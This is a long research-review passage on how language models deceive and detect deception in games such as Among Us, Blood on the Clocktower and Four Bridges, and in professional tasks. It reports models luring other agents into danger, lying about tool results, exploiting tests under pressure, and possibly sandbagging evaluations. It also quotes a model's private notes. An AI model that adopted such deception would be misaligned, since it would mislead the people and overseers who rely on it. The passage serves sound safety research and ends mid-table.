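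Cicero usually beat people, although USC Viterbi reports that it was less deceptive than they were. The best evidence that breaking agreements can help comes from Kramár and colleagues' deviators, agents that broke agreements and won more often than honest agents. Both used the same networks, so greater skill cannot explain the difference. The advantage mostly disappeared when other agents punished the deviators. A language model's gain from lying should therefore depend heavily on its opponents. Testing it against six copies of a small model that rarely notice a broken promise would overstate how much lying helps against players who remember.

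## How well do models lie, and catch liars, when the rules assign them to?

By late 2026 the best models could keep up a bluff against several players for most of a game, and they had become much harder to fool. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found that stronger models playing *Among Us* had improved more at deceiving than at detecting deception. Newer results suggest the opposite, and part of the 2025 gap may come from how the ratings work.

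The evidence comes from hidden-role games, in which a few players secretly work against the rest. The software assigns the roles, so researchers know who the impostors are. If an impostor claims to be an ordinary crew member, researchers know that the claim is false and that the impostor was told its real role. They can also check whether the player voted out was an impostor. Researchers can't be as certain that a broken promise in Diplomacy was a lie.

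Some false statements in these games are mistakes. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, tested 21 models in more than 8,700 games and found that innocent players often made things up. Adding a check on what players said cut their rate of invented claims from 26.3% to 7.8%. Without such a check, a false alibi is weak evidence of guilt, both for the other players and for a researcher counting lies.

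### Two impostors among seven players

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran the video game Among Us as text. Five crewmates move between rooms and complete tasks. Two impostors kill crewmates, travel through vents that only they can use, and pretend to do tasks. When a player reports a body or calls an emergency meeting, everyone still alive talks for three rounds and then votes on whom to eject. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting both impostors. The impostors win if they outnumber the crew or if 50 steps pass first.

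The LessWrong post *Among Us: A Sandbox for Agentic Deception* describes a game in which deception is assigned, although the prompts never tell a model to lie. They give only the rules and each player's objective, from which the impostors inferred that they should deceive. In 400 games between two open models, a judge model found that crewmates almost never lied and that impostors sometimes told the truth, apparently to gain trust.

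For the main comparison, the researchers ran 2,054 games with 18 models, with randomly chosen models filling the seven places in each game. They rated each model separately on its results as an impostor ("Deception Elo") and as a crewmate ("Detection Elo").

Elo ratings come from chess. Every model starts at 1500. If an impostor has rating *R*ᵢ and the crewmates average *R*_c, the impostor's expected score, which is its chance of winning in a game without draws, is

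*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*_c − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

After the game, its new rating is

*R*ᵢ + 32 (*S* − *E*),

where *S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1600 has a 64% chance against crewmates who average 1500. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't, because the ratings had predicted a win. Only the difference between ratings matters. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76%, and a lead of 400 means 91%.

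Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models. When playing as crewmates, however, smaller and older models did about as well as the reasoning models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso concluded that frontier models were improving more at deception than at detecting it.

### A possible flaw in the comparison

A model has more chance to stand out in its impostor rating than in its crewmate rating, because an impostor is half of its team, while a crewmate is one of five models that share the same result.

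Suppose a team is as strong as the average of its members, and one model is 200 points better than all the others in both roles. As an impostor, it raises its team's average by 100 points, and the team wins 64% of the time. As a crewmate, it raises the average by only 40 points, and the team wins 56% of the time. The model's deception rating would settle about 100 points above the other models' and its detection rating about 40 points above, even though it is equally good at both.

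The calculation simplifies real teams, where one skilled crewmate might persuade the other four and so count for more than a fifth. But it does predict the pattern the researchers found, in which strong models were far ahead of the others as impostors but close to them as crewmates.

In their 400 games between Llama 3.3 and the smaller Phi-4, Llama won more often as the impostor and Phi-4 won more often as the crewmate. This is separate evidence consistent with the idea that larger models are relatively better at deceiving, though it comes from only one pair of models.

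Both ratings also depend on wins, and a team can win without deceiving or detecting anyone. The crew may finish its tasks, and the impostors may kill quickly or stall until time runs out.

### What form do the lies take?

Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, studied what players say rather than who wins. They ran 1,100 games of Among Us with four to eight players, all using Llama 3.2, and had Google's Gemini sort deceptive statements by type.

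| Type | Example | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | Says it was near Storage but didn't really see what happened | 91.2% |
| Falsification | Claims to have been in Medbay throughout, when it was in Electrical after a kill | 2.2% |
| Concealment | Mentions finishing its tasks but not the killing nearby | 0.7% |
| Missing or unclear | | 6.0% |

The mix of these statement types did not differ significantly between games won and lost (p = 0.22), and the number of statements of each type did not predict the winner. Crews won far more often when their discussions led to ejections, but longer discussions made almost no difference.

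The 91% probably reflects how vaguely the model talks more than how it lies. Equivocation was also the most common label for crewmates, who had no secret role to protect. Gemini's labels matched human labels 86% of the time, but that test used only 50 statements, and raters can agree that a remark is vague without knowing whether it was meant to mislead.

Milkowski and Weninger also found more equivocation in games with more ejections (a correlation of about 0.57), and suggest that impostors become evasive under suspicion. A simpler explanation is that each ejection requires a meeting, so games with many ejections contain more talk of every kind.

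Llama 3.2 was already an old model in 2026, and a better liar might use outright falsehoods more often or more profitably.

### Catching a liar from the inside

The other players can judge an impostor only by what it says and does. Researchers with access to the model can also look at its activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained linear probes, a type of simple classifier, on Phi-4's activations to tell honest from dishonest text.

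One probe, trained without any data from Among Us, detected deceptive play in the game with an AUROC of 0.99 and lying with an AUROC of 0.94. For deception, the AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive output above a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing would give 0.5.

That is much better than any of the methods for finding lies in Diplomacy messages, but the task was easier because nearly all the deception came from impostors, whose prompts state their role. A probe could do well by recognising that the model had read the word "impostor", as Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. They also tried to make impostors more honest by changing internal features linked to honesty and deception. Small changes had no effect, and larger ones made the model produce nonsense.

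### Blood on the Clocktower

The most striking examples of lying by current models come from a harder game, Blood on the Clocktower, which resembles Werewolf or Mafia. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel spent about $20,000 having models play it, and he describes the rules and results in *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (2026).

A good team faces a smaller evil team led by the Demon. Only the evil players know who their teammates are. Every player has a role with its own power, such as learning something about another player. Each day the players vote on someone to execute, and each night the Demon secretly kills someone. The good team wins by executing the Demon, and the evil team wins if it kills off the good team first. Good players must pool what they learn, but some of it may be wrong because evil players lie and some roles give their players false information.

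Patel ranked the models using the results of 386 games. In each game, copies of one model made up the whole good team and copies of another made up the whole evil team. Each game was therefore a match between two models, and Patel did not have to divide credit among teammates. But the ranking covers only cooperation between copies of the same model, which may find it easier to predict each other's plans than different models would.

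A match in a team game should also count as one result, however many players it has. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Lanctot, 2026) reports an error of this kind in a system that chooses which models play each other next. For two team games, the system recorded each match four times, so it overstated how many matches its scheduling had saved in those games. The same error in a ranking would make the ratings look more certain than they are.

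OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came first. It was about 430 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. The Elo formula gives

1 / (1 + 10^(−430/400)) = 0.92,

which matches Patel's statement that Astra wins about 92% of its games against Opus 4.6. His ratings therefore seem to use the standard scale. The match also suggests that 92% is a prediction from the ratings, and the two models may have met in only a few of the 386 games.

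Astra has a still larger lead over GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model from March. Blanco (2026), in *El benchmark donde las IA mienten para ganar*, an article on a web-hosting company's blog, puts the gap at 580 points, which gives Astra an expected score of 97% against GPT-5.4. Blanco also reports that the project's website has published 538 games, more than the ranking uses, with the players' full reasoning.

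### Two bluffs

In one game, Astra played evil against Claude Opus 5.5. The Demon claimed to be the Investigator, a good role that learns who the evil players might be. One of its teammates, the Baron, had a power that worked even after death, so he privately suggested that the Demon accuse him. The good team executed the Baron, and the Undertaker, a good player who can learn an executed player's role, confirmed that he had been evil. This made the Demon look like an honest Investigator. It became the most trusted player and killed the others one by one until evil won.

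In the other game, Opus 5.5 played evil and Opus 4.6 played good. One good player was the Saint, whose execution would immediately win the game for evil. The town had correctly identified the Demon, but an evil player knew that if he died, she would become the new Demon and the game would continue. She joined the calls to execute the Demon and proposed treating the result as a test of the Saint. If the game didn't end, the Saint must have been lying and should die next. The Saint, sure that the Demon's death would end the game, agreed. The Demon used his last words to support the plan.

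Both bluffs depended on true accusations. The Baron was evil, and the player whom the heir denounced was the Demon. These teammates were more useful to the bluffers dead than alive because the good players could confirm, or thought they could confirm, what the accusations meant. The bluffers used correct claims to seem honest, and a method that checks statements one at a time would have missed this part of the deception.

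Patel picked these games because they impressed him, so they show what the models can do when they play well. He also says the games reveal limits in how models plan and reason over a long game.

### How stable are the rankings?

A separate project, Clocktower Radio, has models play the same game in mirrored pairs, so that each model plays both sides. The good side won 60% of 1,322 games, so a model that played good more often would otherwise look better than it was.

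The project replaced Elo with a Bradley-Terry model in April 2026. Both methods relate ratings to chances of winning in the same way, but Bradley-Terry fits all the results together, so the order of the games doesn't matter. According to Clocktower Radio's *Changelog*, the new ratings are similar but more stable.

The project's leaderboard from spring 2026, before Astra, ranks the models in a different order from Patel's. Blanco's figures imply that Opus 4.6 was about 150 points ahead of GPT-5.4 and should beat it 70% of the time. On Clocktower Radio, GPT-5.4 on a low reasoning setting was 42 points ahead of Opus 4.6. The margins of error are 55 and 77 points, so GPT-5.4 may not really be ahead, but it would be surprising if it were 150 points behind. The prompts, the reasoning settings or chance in Patel's games could explain the difference. Changing the harness is unlikely to erase a gap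 as large as Astra's, but it might erase smaller ones.

Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* also rates models separately by role, in the game Werewolf, and GPT-5 clearly led its first table. The Decoder reports that each game had two werewolves and four villagers, and that each pair of models played ten games per role. Two equally good models would split ten games 7–3 or more unevenly about a third of the time, so the results for any single pair are weak evidence of which model is better.

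### Are models still better at deceiving than detecting?

Before the Among Us ratings, work by O'Gara in 2023 found that stronger models deceived more effectively because they were more persuasive in discussion, according to *Lies We Can See* (2026). The question is whether models improve more at deceiving than at detecting deception as they get stronger.

Clocktower Radio's results suggest that they don't. I̲n̲ the table, each figure is a simple average over ten entries on the leaderboard.

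| | Win rate as good | Win rate as evil |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-rated entries | 75.9% | 54.6% |
| Ten lowest-rated entries | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Difference | 36.7 points | 26.4 points |

The stronger models have a larger lead on the good side, which has to find the liars. When the win rates are converted to the Elo scale, the gap is about 275 points as good and 194 as evil. Each model fills a whole team in these matches, so its skill isn't diluted on the larger side as it was in the mixed games of Among Us.

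Results from Patel's newer games seem consistent with this. Blanco reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models do almost equally well when they play evil, and that OpenAI's lead comes from playing good, where its models are more sceptical of isolated pieces of evidence. However, good players in Clocktower also need to use their powers well and solve a logical puzzle, so winning as good doesn't depend only on catching liars.

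Mirakhor measured detection more directly, by asking players what they believed at fixed points in each Among Us meeting. Models' ratings as crewmates correlated strongly with their detection ability (0.81). Their ratings as impostors correlated only weakly with success at deceiving (0.22) and more strongly with staying alive (0.47). Larger open models were better at detection but not at deception. Large commercial models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro) were also better at detection than small ones, but about equally good at deception.

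If this is right, the "Deception Elo" of 2025 largely measured skills other than lying. An impostor can win by killing efficiently and avoiding witnesses, even if nobody believes what it says.

The result for deception is less certain than the one for detection. With 20 models, a rough 95% interval for the correlation of 0.22 runs from −0.25 to 0.60, so a moderate relationship is possible. The models' deception scores also barely varied, which makes a strong correlation with them less likely. Beliefs recorded in meetings may not capture deception that happens earlier, such as faking a task in front of a witness. *Lies We Can See* sets a version of Among Us in Minecraft, where agents see images and move around, partly because text-only games are poor tests of nonverbal deception.

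Detection also depends on how the harness organises discussion. When Mirakhor removed a staged debate from the meetings, the crew's accuracy in ejecting impostors fell by 21.6 percentage points. Earlier models may therefore have seemed weak at detecting impostors partly because of how their meetings were organised.

In the best evidence from 2026, stronger models improve at least as much at detecting deception as at deceiving, so on balance the claim that progress favours deception no longer looks right for these games. Stronger models can still be deceived, though. The good team that trusted Astra's false Investigator was made up of copies of Opus 5.5, one of the strongest models available.

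### What a game with assigned liars cannot show

A rating compares a model only with the others in its pool. Unless people play too, a high rating doesn't show whether a model would fool a person or spot a human liar. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso plan to run trials with people.

As with the ultimatum game, the models have probably read about these games. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso think this is likely for Among Us. The models still need new lies in each game, though, because an alibi has to fit what the other players saw.

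These games measure a model's ability to deceive, not its inclination, because an impostor that tells the truth about its role loses, and every player has agreed to rules under which some of them will lie. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose such a game because they found it surprisingly hard to get models to deceive without forcing a situation or persona on them. They accept that Among Us requires deception, but argue that it is a reasonable stand-in for real situations where deception would help an agent reach its goals. The game can show how well an agent might deceive in those situations, but not whether it would choose to. Casey and colleagues designed their game with the deadly room to test that choice.

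A low win rate could mean that a model cannot lie well or that it is holding back. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso warn that a future model might play the impostor badly on purpose so that researchers underestimate it. A model trained to be honest might also hold back, without trying to mislead researchers.

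## Do models deceive when nobody tells them to?

Models do deceive without being told to, and in some settings they do it most of the time. In Casey and colleagues' game with the deadly room, eight leading models deceived the other players in 73% of runs, although no prompt told them to. The rate ranged from 6% for one model to 100% for three others, and it fell sharply when the other players knew that someone had information to share. The 73% figure is based on a broad definition of deception that includes silence.

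### One agent knows which room is deadly

In the game Four Bridges, four agents choose among four rooms. Three rooms contain food and the fourth is the "death room". One player, the informed agent, privately learns from the software which room is deadly. The others know that one room is deadly, but not which one, and they don't know that anyone has this information.

An agent alone in a food room scores 2 points. Two agents that share a food room score 1 each, and three or more score nothing. An agent loses a point for entering the death room or for failing to vote. The agents have 35 seconds to talk, then another 35 in which they can also vote for a room. Votes are final, and everyone sees each vote as it registers.

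If nobody gives a warning and each agent takes a different room, three of them score 2 and the fourth loses a point, for a total of 5. If the informed agent gives a warning and everyone heeds it, two agents have to share a room, and the best possible scores are 2, 2, 1 and 1, for a total of 6. A warning helps the group but can lower the informed agent's own score. If that agent is equally likely to get any of those four scores, its expected score is 1.5, compared with 2 for keeping quiet and taking a food room alone. It can still score 2 after an honest warning if it claims a room first.

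Each of the eight models was the informed agent in 49 runs, against a balanced mix of the other seven. The table gives the number of runs in each category.

| Informed model | Lured | Withheld | Other deception | Mixed | Honest | Deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 44 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 40 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Grok 4.6 | 13 | 34 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
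| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24 | 19 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 90% |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 | 22 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 8 | 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3 | 21 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 45 | 6% |
| All | 159 | 122 | 4 | 27 | 80 | 73% |

An agent "lured" if it suggested the death room to a particular player. It "withheld" if it gave no warning, or if it endorsed someone else's plan that put a player in the death room. Mixed runs contained both honest and deceptive acts and count as neither.

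### Luring and silence

Without the "withheld" runs, the overall rate falls from 73% to 42%, and the models differ widely. Grok 4.6 drops from 100% to 31% and GPT-5.6 Luna from 49% to 6%, while Claude Opus 5 is still at 90%. The 42% figure is probably too low, though, because approving a plan that will kill another player is worse than saying nothing, and the counts don't separate the two.

Outright false statements were rare. In one run, Opus 5 claimed the west room for itself and proposed a room for each of the others, including the death room in the east. It wrote in its private notes that whoever took that room would die, but "that's not my problem". Its proposal contained nothing false, but was misleading because the others would assume that Opus was choosing as blindly as they were.

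Some luring may come from a habit of making plans. Any plan that puts one agent in each room sends someone to the death room, so a model that always proposes such a plan will often count as luring. Opus 5 opened by telling the others where to go, or which room to avoid, in all its informed runs and 95% of its uninformed ones, though it did use its private information to protect itself. Grok 4.6 opened this way in 64% of its uninformed runs but only 2% of its informed ones, so having the information seems to have made it quieter.

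The criteria for "honest" are also fairly lenient. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 steered the others away from the death room but falsely said it was acting on a gut feeling. The run still counts as honest because the warning was useful.

### When honest warnings meet doubt

Honesty helped the uninformed agents surprisingly little. When the informed agent named the death room, at least one of them still entered it in 81% of runs, compared with 95% of all other runs.

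Casey and colleagues looked at 237 uninformed agents that had an honest informed agent in their game. Of those that expressed doubt about a warning, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the rest. Doubt was common even among the strongest models, such as Opus 5, which expressed it 84% of the time.

This is a correlation, and doubt may not have caused all of the difference. Some honest agents named the death room, while others only hinted at danger or steered players elsewhere without giving a reason. A vague warning could both prompt more questions and be easier to ignore. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the doubters were mostly agents whose assigned room had just turned out to be deadly. Only 15 of the 237 were in that position, and they expressed doubt less often than the others.

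The doubters also had reason for doubt, because their instructions said that nobody could identify the death room by looking at it, and nothing suggested that another player might know. In a later experiment, one agent responded to a true warning by citing this rule, accused the informed agent of wanting the food room for itself, and stuck to its own plan to enter the death room.

### When everyone knows that someone knows

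In a second version of the game, the prompts told all the players that one of them knew which room was deadly, without saying who. Deception fell steeply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 90% to 0%, and Opus 5 from 100% to 18%. The players who didn't know which room was deadly also took warnings more seriously. Somebody entered the death room in only one of 229 honest runs, compared with 88% of honest runs in the original version.

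Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 continued to deceive at high rates, and the remaining deception became more blatant. The number of runs classed as "misled", in which the informed agent made a false statement about a room or about what it knew, rose from 1 to 42, and 28 of those were Grok's. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

Casey and colleagues think the change happened mainly because the uninformed agents asked more questions, which forced the informed agent to choose between telling the truth and lying. But the informed agent also knew from the start that the others were aware, so it may have expected them to ask questions or to believe it. Changing the prompt for one side at a time would help separate these explanations.

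Raising the stakes for the victims had much less effect. In a third version, the informed agent's instructions said the death room was permanently fatal. Opus 5's rate fell from 100% to 76%, but every other model stayed within ten points of its original rate.

### Did the prompt ask for it?

The prompt tells the informed agent to maximise its score and stresses that its information is private. Casey and colleagues argue that a rational action can still be deceptive, even if a model that kept quiet was only doing what the game required. They accept that a model may care less about the consequences if it thinks it is only playing a game.

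Their reply is more convincing about luring than about silence. Sonnet 5 wrote in its notes that revealing the information could be against the rules. An agent that stays silent for that reason may be trying to keep a confidence, but keeping a confidence does not require sending another player to the death room. The second version of the game is also evidence against the objection, since its prompt still called the information private and asked for the highest score, yet most models usually shared what they knew.

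### Do false messages follow the payoffs?

If models deceive because it helps them, they should deceive less when they have nothing to gain. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, tested this with 18 models and much simpler games. The model chose option A or B, then wrote a message to the other player, who chose next. The researchers counted how often the message contradicted the model's choice.

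In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model scores if the two choices match and the other player scores if they differ. Suppose the model has chosen A. If it writes that it chose B, a trusting opponent will pick A in order to differ, and the model wins. The researchers compared this game with three others in which a false message should be less useful:

- **No points at stake.** Every outcome is worth zero. Eleven of the 18 models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies.
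- **A message that comes too late.** The other player has already chosen. Again, 11 models misrepresented their choice more often when the message could still make a difference.
- **A cooperative game.** In Stag Hunt, both players do best by choosing A together. Only four models misrepresented their choice more often in Matching Pennies than here.

After correcting for the number of comparisons, Taylor and Bergen find that the payoff effect survives in only four models. Stag Hunt may also have been a poor control. A player who chooses A gets nothing if the other chooses B, whereas B is safe. Models announced A and then chose B in 244 trials, and did the reverse in 66. Announcing A and choosing B secures the safe payoff while encouraging the other player to take the risk, so there may have been a selfish reason to deceive in this game too.

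The highest rate of false messages in Matching Pennies was about 50%, which is the optimal rate against an opponent who knows how often the player lies. If the player lies with probability *ℓ*, this opponent can believe every message and be right with probability 1 − *ℓ*, or disbelieve every message and be right with probability *ℓ*, so the player does best when *ℓ* is one half. However, a model whose messages were unrelated to its choices would also contradict itself half the time. The lower rates in the control games make such carelessness less likely, but they don't show that any model worked out the best strategy.

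Wording also affected the results. One model, Llama 3 70B, misrepresented its choices in Matching Pennies less often when the researchers made it clearer what the other player knew.

### Inducements at work

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DECEPEVAL*, tested whether circumstances have a similar effect in professional tasks. They wrote 1,532 tasks from 28 fields, such as clinical trials and financial compliance, each in a neutral version and an "induced" one. The facts, tools and requirements are the same in both, but the induced version adds one of four things:

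- pressure, such as a warning that a missed deadline could lead to the agent's replacement
- an incentive, such as a better ranking
- an opportunity, such as a system that doesn't check the agent's claims
- a conflict between honesty and another demand

An agent counts as deceptive if it misrepresents facts it has seen. For example, it might claim to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file doesn't exist. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, labelled the results and agreed with human volunteers on 97% of a sample of 100. The table gives simple averages over the nine models tested.

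| Type of task | Neutral | Induced |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Coding | 9.7% | 37.3% |
| Long projects in which the facts change | 31.3% | 87.0% |

A low neutral rate was no guarantee of resistance. On long projects, Grok 4.5 went from 3.1% to 99.6%.

Some of the inducements come close to an instruction to deceive. In one conflict task, new evidence contradicts the original conclusion of a review, but the agent's department requires it to preserve that conclusion without reopening the review. The agent can still answer honestly, but if it gives a false answer, it may be obeying its employer. The neutral rates are therefore better evidence than the induced rates of deception that nobody asked for. The induced rates indicate how easily an employer could push an agent into deceiving.

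In the tool tasks, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. A LessWrong post, *Write-up of a recent research sprint looking at factors influencing strategic deception*, reports nearly the opposite. In its experiment, models could inflate their own performance figures before a budget decision, and they were far more willing to lie to avoid a loss than to make a gain. GPT-5 and Claude 4.0 also lied more as the amount of money grew. The two experiments used different tasks and different threats, replacement in the first and a smaller budget in the second, so it is unclear whether possible gains or losses lead models to deceive more.

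Adding more inducements to deceive can reduce deception. Xu and colleagues tested Opus 5 on tool tasks with an incentive, then added pressure, conflict and opportunity one after another. Deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3%, while refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Many of the responses included safety warnings, so the researchers suggest that the model detected the manipulation once it became obvious. If so, a test with obvious manipulation could make a model look safer than it is. The researchers tested only one model and added the inducements in only one order.

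Xu and colleagues also suggest that coding had the lowest induced deception rate because tests can expose a false claim about code. That would fit Four Bridges, where models deceived less once other players knew there was something to ask about. But the coding tasks differ from the others in many ways, and "deception" in coding includes exploiting the tests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checking.

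### Signals and actions in a nuclear crisis

Most of these experiments involve a single decision or one continuous task. The simulated nuclear crises mentioned earlier lasted many turns, so models had time to build a reputation and use it. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives the full results. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. On each turn, the two models, playing opposing leaders, publicly announced an intention and chose an action without seeing the other's choice. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the action did not have to match the announcement.

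Claude and GPT-5.2 matched their announcements 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini 50%. Claude's results varied with the severity of the action, which Payne scores on a scale up to 1,000:

| Claude's action | Matched the announcement | Milder than announced | More aggressive than announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 200 | 84% | 13% | 3% |
| 200 to 500 | 27% | 3% | 70% |
| Above 500 | 40% | 0% | 60% |

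The table is weaker evidence than it looks for Payne's view that Claude built up trust to exploit it, because it appears to group turns by what Claude did, not by what it announced. If a player picked both its announcement and its action at random from "mild" and "severe", half of its severe actions would go further than announced and none would fall short, while the reverse would hold for its mild actions. Claude wasn't random, since its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at the low end, but some of the contrast would appear without any plan to deceive.

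The simulation also includes random accidents that replace a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knows it was an accident. This can make a truthful announcement look false. In one game, GPT-5.2 announced a level of 725 on its final turn and chose 725, but an accident raised it to 1,000. Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting a reputation for restraint. A better example of a false announcement comes from the turn before, when GPT-5.2 announced 350 and chose 80.

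GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline but six of its eight games with one. Without a deadline, it was usually restrained and did what it announced. The difference mainly shows that it became more aggressive when time was running out, not less honest. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

Part of the behaviour came from assigned roles. Gemini described its unpredictability as a deliberate tool, but the prompts had described one of the two leaders as unpredictable. The models chose when to mislead, though the persona may have encouraged them to.

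### No model is honest everywhere

Four models took part in both Four Bridges and DecepEval. The last three columns give their rates in DecepEval's induced tasks.

| | Four Bridges | Tools | Coding | Long projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 36.0% | 64.4% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 36.8% | 31.7% | 47.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 36.2% | 68.1% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 45.5% | 27.3% | 84.7% |

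GPT-5.6 Terra was by far the most honest of the four models in Four Bridges, but it had the highest rates of deception in the tool tasks and the long projects. A model's record in one of these tests is therefore a poor guide to its behavior in another, let alone in real use.

More capable models are not consistently more honest or more deceptive. In Taylor and Bergen's games, models that did better on two reasoning tests tended to adapt their false messages more to the situation. Four of the six correlations were significant, ranging from 0.53 to 0.59. Qwen and Mistral models with extra reasoning training also misrepresented their choices more than the ordinary versions. In Four Bridges, the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI were no more honest than the weaker ones, though OpenAI's middle model was the most honest of all. In DecepEval, more capable models tended to deceive less in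 tool tasks but slightly more in coding. Better reasoning may help a model identify when deception would be useful, but whether it then deceives seems to depend on its training and the task.

### Making a model more honest

The simplest remedy is to ask models not to lie. When Taylor and Bergen added the sentence "Remember that lying is morally wrong" to the prompt for Matching Pennies, eight of the 18 models misrepresented their choices significantly less often. GPT-4 Turbo stopped altogether, while Llama 3 70B still did so relatively often.

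Casey and colleagues tried two methods that need access to the model itself. The informed agent was Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and the other agents were three copies of Gemma 4 31B. The first method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activations as it writes. Earlier research had found a direction in those activations that separates honest from dishonest text. When the activations fall on the dishonest side, the software moves them to the honest average plus α standard deviations, so a higher α means a stronger push. The second, CATCH, trains the model towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones while disturbing its input, so that it should stay honest in unfamiliar conditions.

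| Informed agent (49 runs each) | Deceptive | Named the death room | Someone else entered it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 86% | 2% | 92% | 1.80 |
| Steering, α = 0 | 67% | 6% | 80% | 1.76 |
| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 39% | 69% | 1.71 |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 67% | 12% | 1.33 |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 1.27 |
| CATCH | 6% | 94% | 22% | 1.37 |

Both methods worked well in this game. The 4% at α = 24 makes the result look better than it was, because another 29% of runs were mixed, often with the model steering someone towards the death room before giving a warning. At α = 36, 8% of runs were mixed. The informed agent's score also fell as it became more honest. This would be expected, because agents that avoid the death room share the food, but the researchers could not rule out that a loss of ability contributed.

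Strong steering may have side effects that the main experiment was unlikely to reveal, because the experiment limited the model's private notes to 300 characters. When the researchers replayed a game without this limit at α = 36, the model sometimes got stuck repeating itself, once for 976 tokens. Some of the researchers had helped develop the two methods, so replication by another group would be valuable.

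The steered model at α = 36 wrote longer warnings than the CATCH-trained model, whose warnings were often a single line. Only 4% of the agents that received the steered model's warnings expressed doubt, compared with 37% of those that received the CATCH-trained model's. That may be why someone still entered the death room in 22% of the CATCH-trained model's runs, although the model named the room in 94% of them.

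## Are teams of agents harder to deceive than one agent?

Teams are not reliably harder to deceive than one agent, but direct evidence is limited. No published experiment seems to have tested a team and a single agent against the same deceptive opponent in a strategy game. In the closest experiment, agents answered questions after false information was introduced, and the team seemed resistant mostly because some members had never seen it. When the deceiver is a member of the team, the team can do worse than one honest agent.

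### Three checkers and one lie

Suppose England falsely promises to support France, and a team of agents runs France. Three of them judge whether to believe the promise, and a lie like this fools each one 30% of the time. If their errors are independent and the team follows the majority, the lie succeeds when it fools at least two of them. The probability of that is

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.189 + 0.027 = 0.216.

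If three agents each believe a lie 30% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote among them is wrong 21.6% of the time. But if all three run on the same model and share the same blind spot, a lie that fools one fools them all, and the figure stays at 30%. Even with independent errors, voting makes the team more likely than a single agent to believe a lie that fools each agent more than half the time. Voting also lowers accuracy on questions that a model usually gets wrong, for the same reason.

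The team could instead refuse any offer that even one member doubts. If the members judge independently, the team would then believe the lie only 2.7% of the time. But if each member also wrongly doubts 20% of honest offers, the team would turn down 48.8% of them, a serious drawback in a game where players need one another's support.

Language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less often than the best single model (90.5%), although at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer, so the errors of a team of stronger models may be less independent.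 Neither study tested deception, but a lie could exploit the same shared weaknesses.

Giving copies of one model different roles may not help much. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested a panel of three agents on six sets of fact-checking questions. The panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above a single agent's to 4.4 points below, though the two used different versions of the model. The agents' errors were strongly correlated, and the panel got 49 of 120 test items wrong whichever prompts it used.

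Discussion can remove what independence the agents have. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of seven models from seven providers judged whether pieces of code were correct. Replacing one judge's vote with the result of an outside check slightly improved the panel's decisions before any debate, but made no difference after one round of debate. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors.

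### The same false passage for one agent and for three

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct comparison. Three open models received questions on common sense, morality and facts, along with short passages that supported a wrong answer. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points.

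The researchers then had three agents debate each question, and gave the passage to none, one, two or all of them. They compared each debate with a majority vote among three answers generated separately, with the passage included in the same number of prompts.

| Agents that read the passage | Debate compared with the vote |
|---|---|
| None | About the same |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions |
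| Two or all three | Up to 24 points better with two of the models, mixed with the third |

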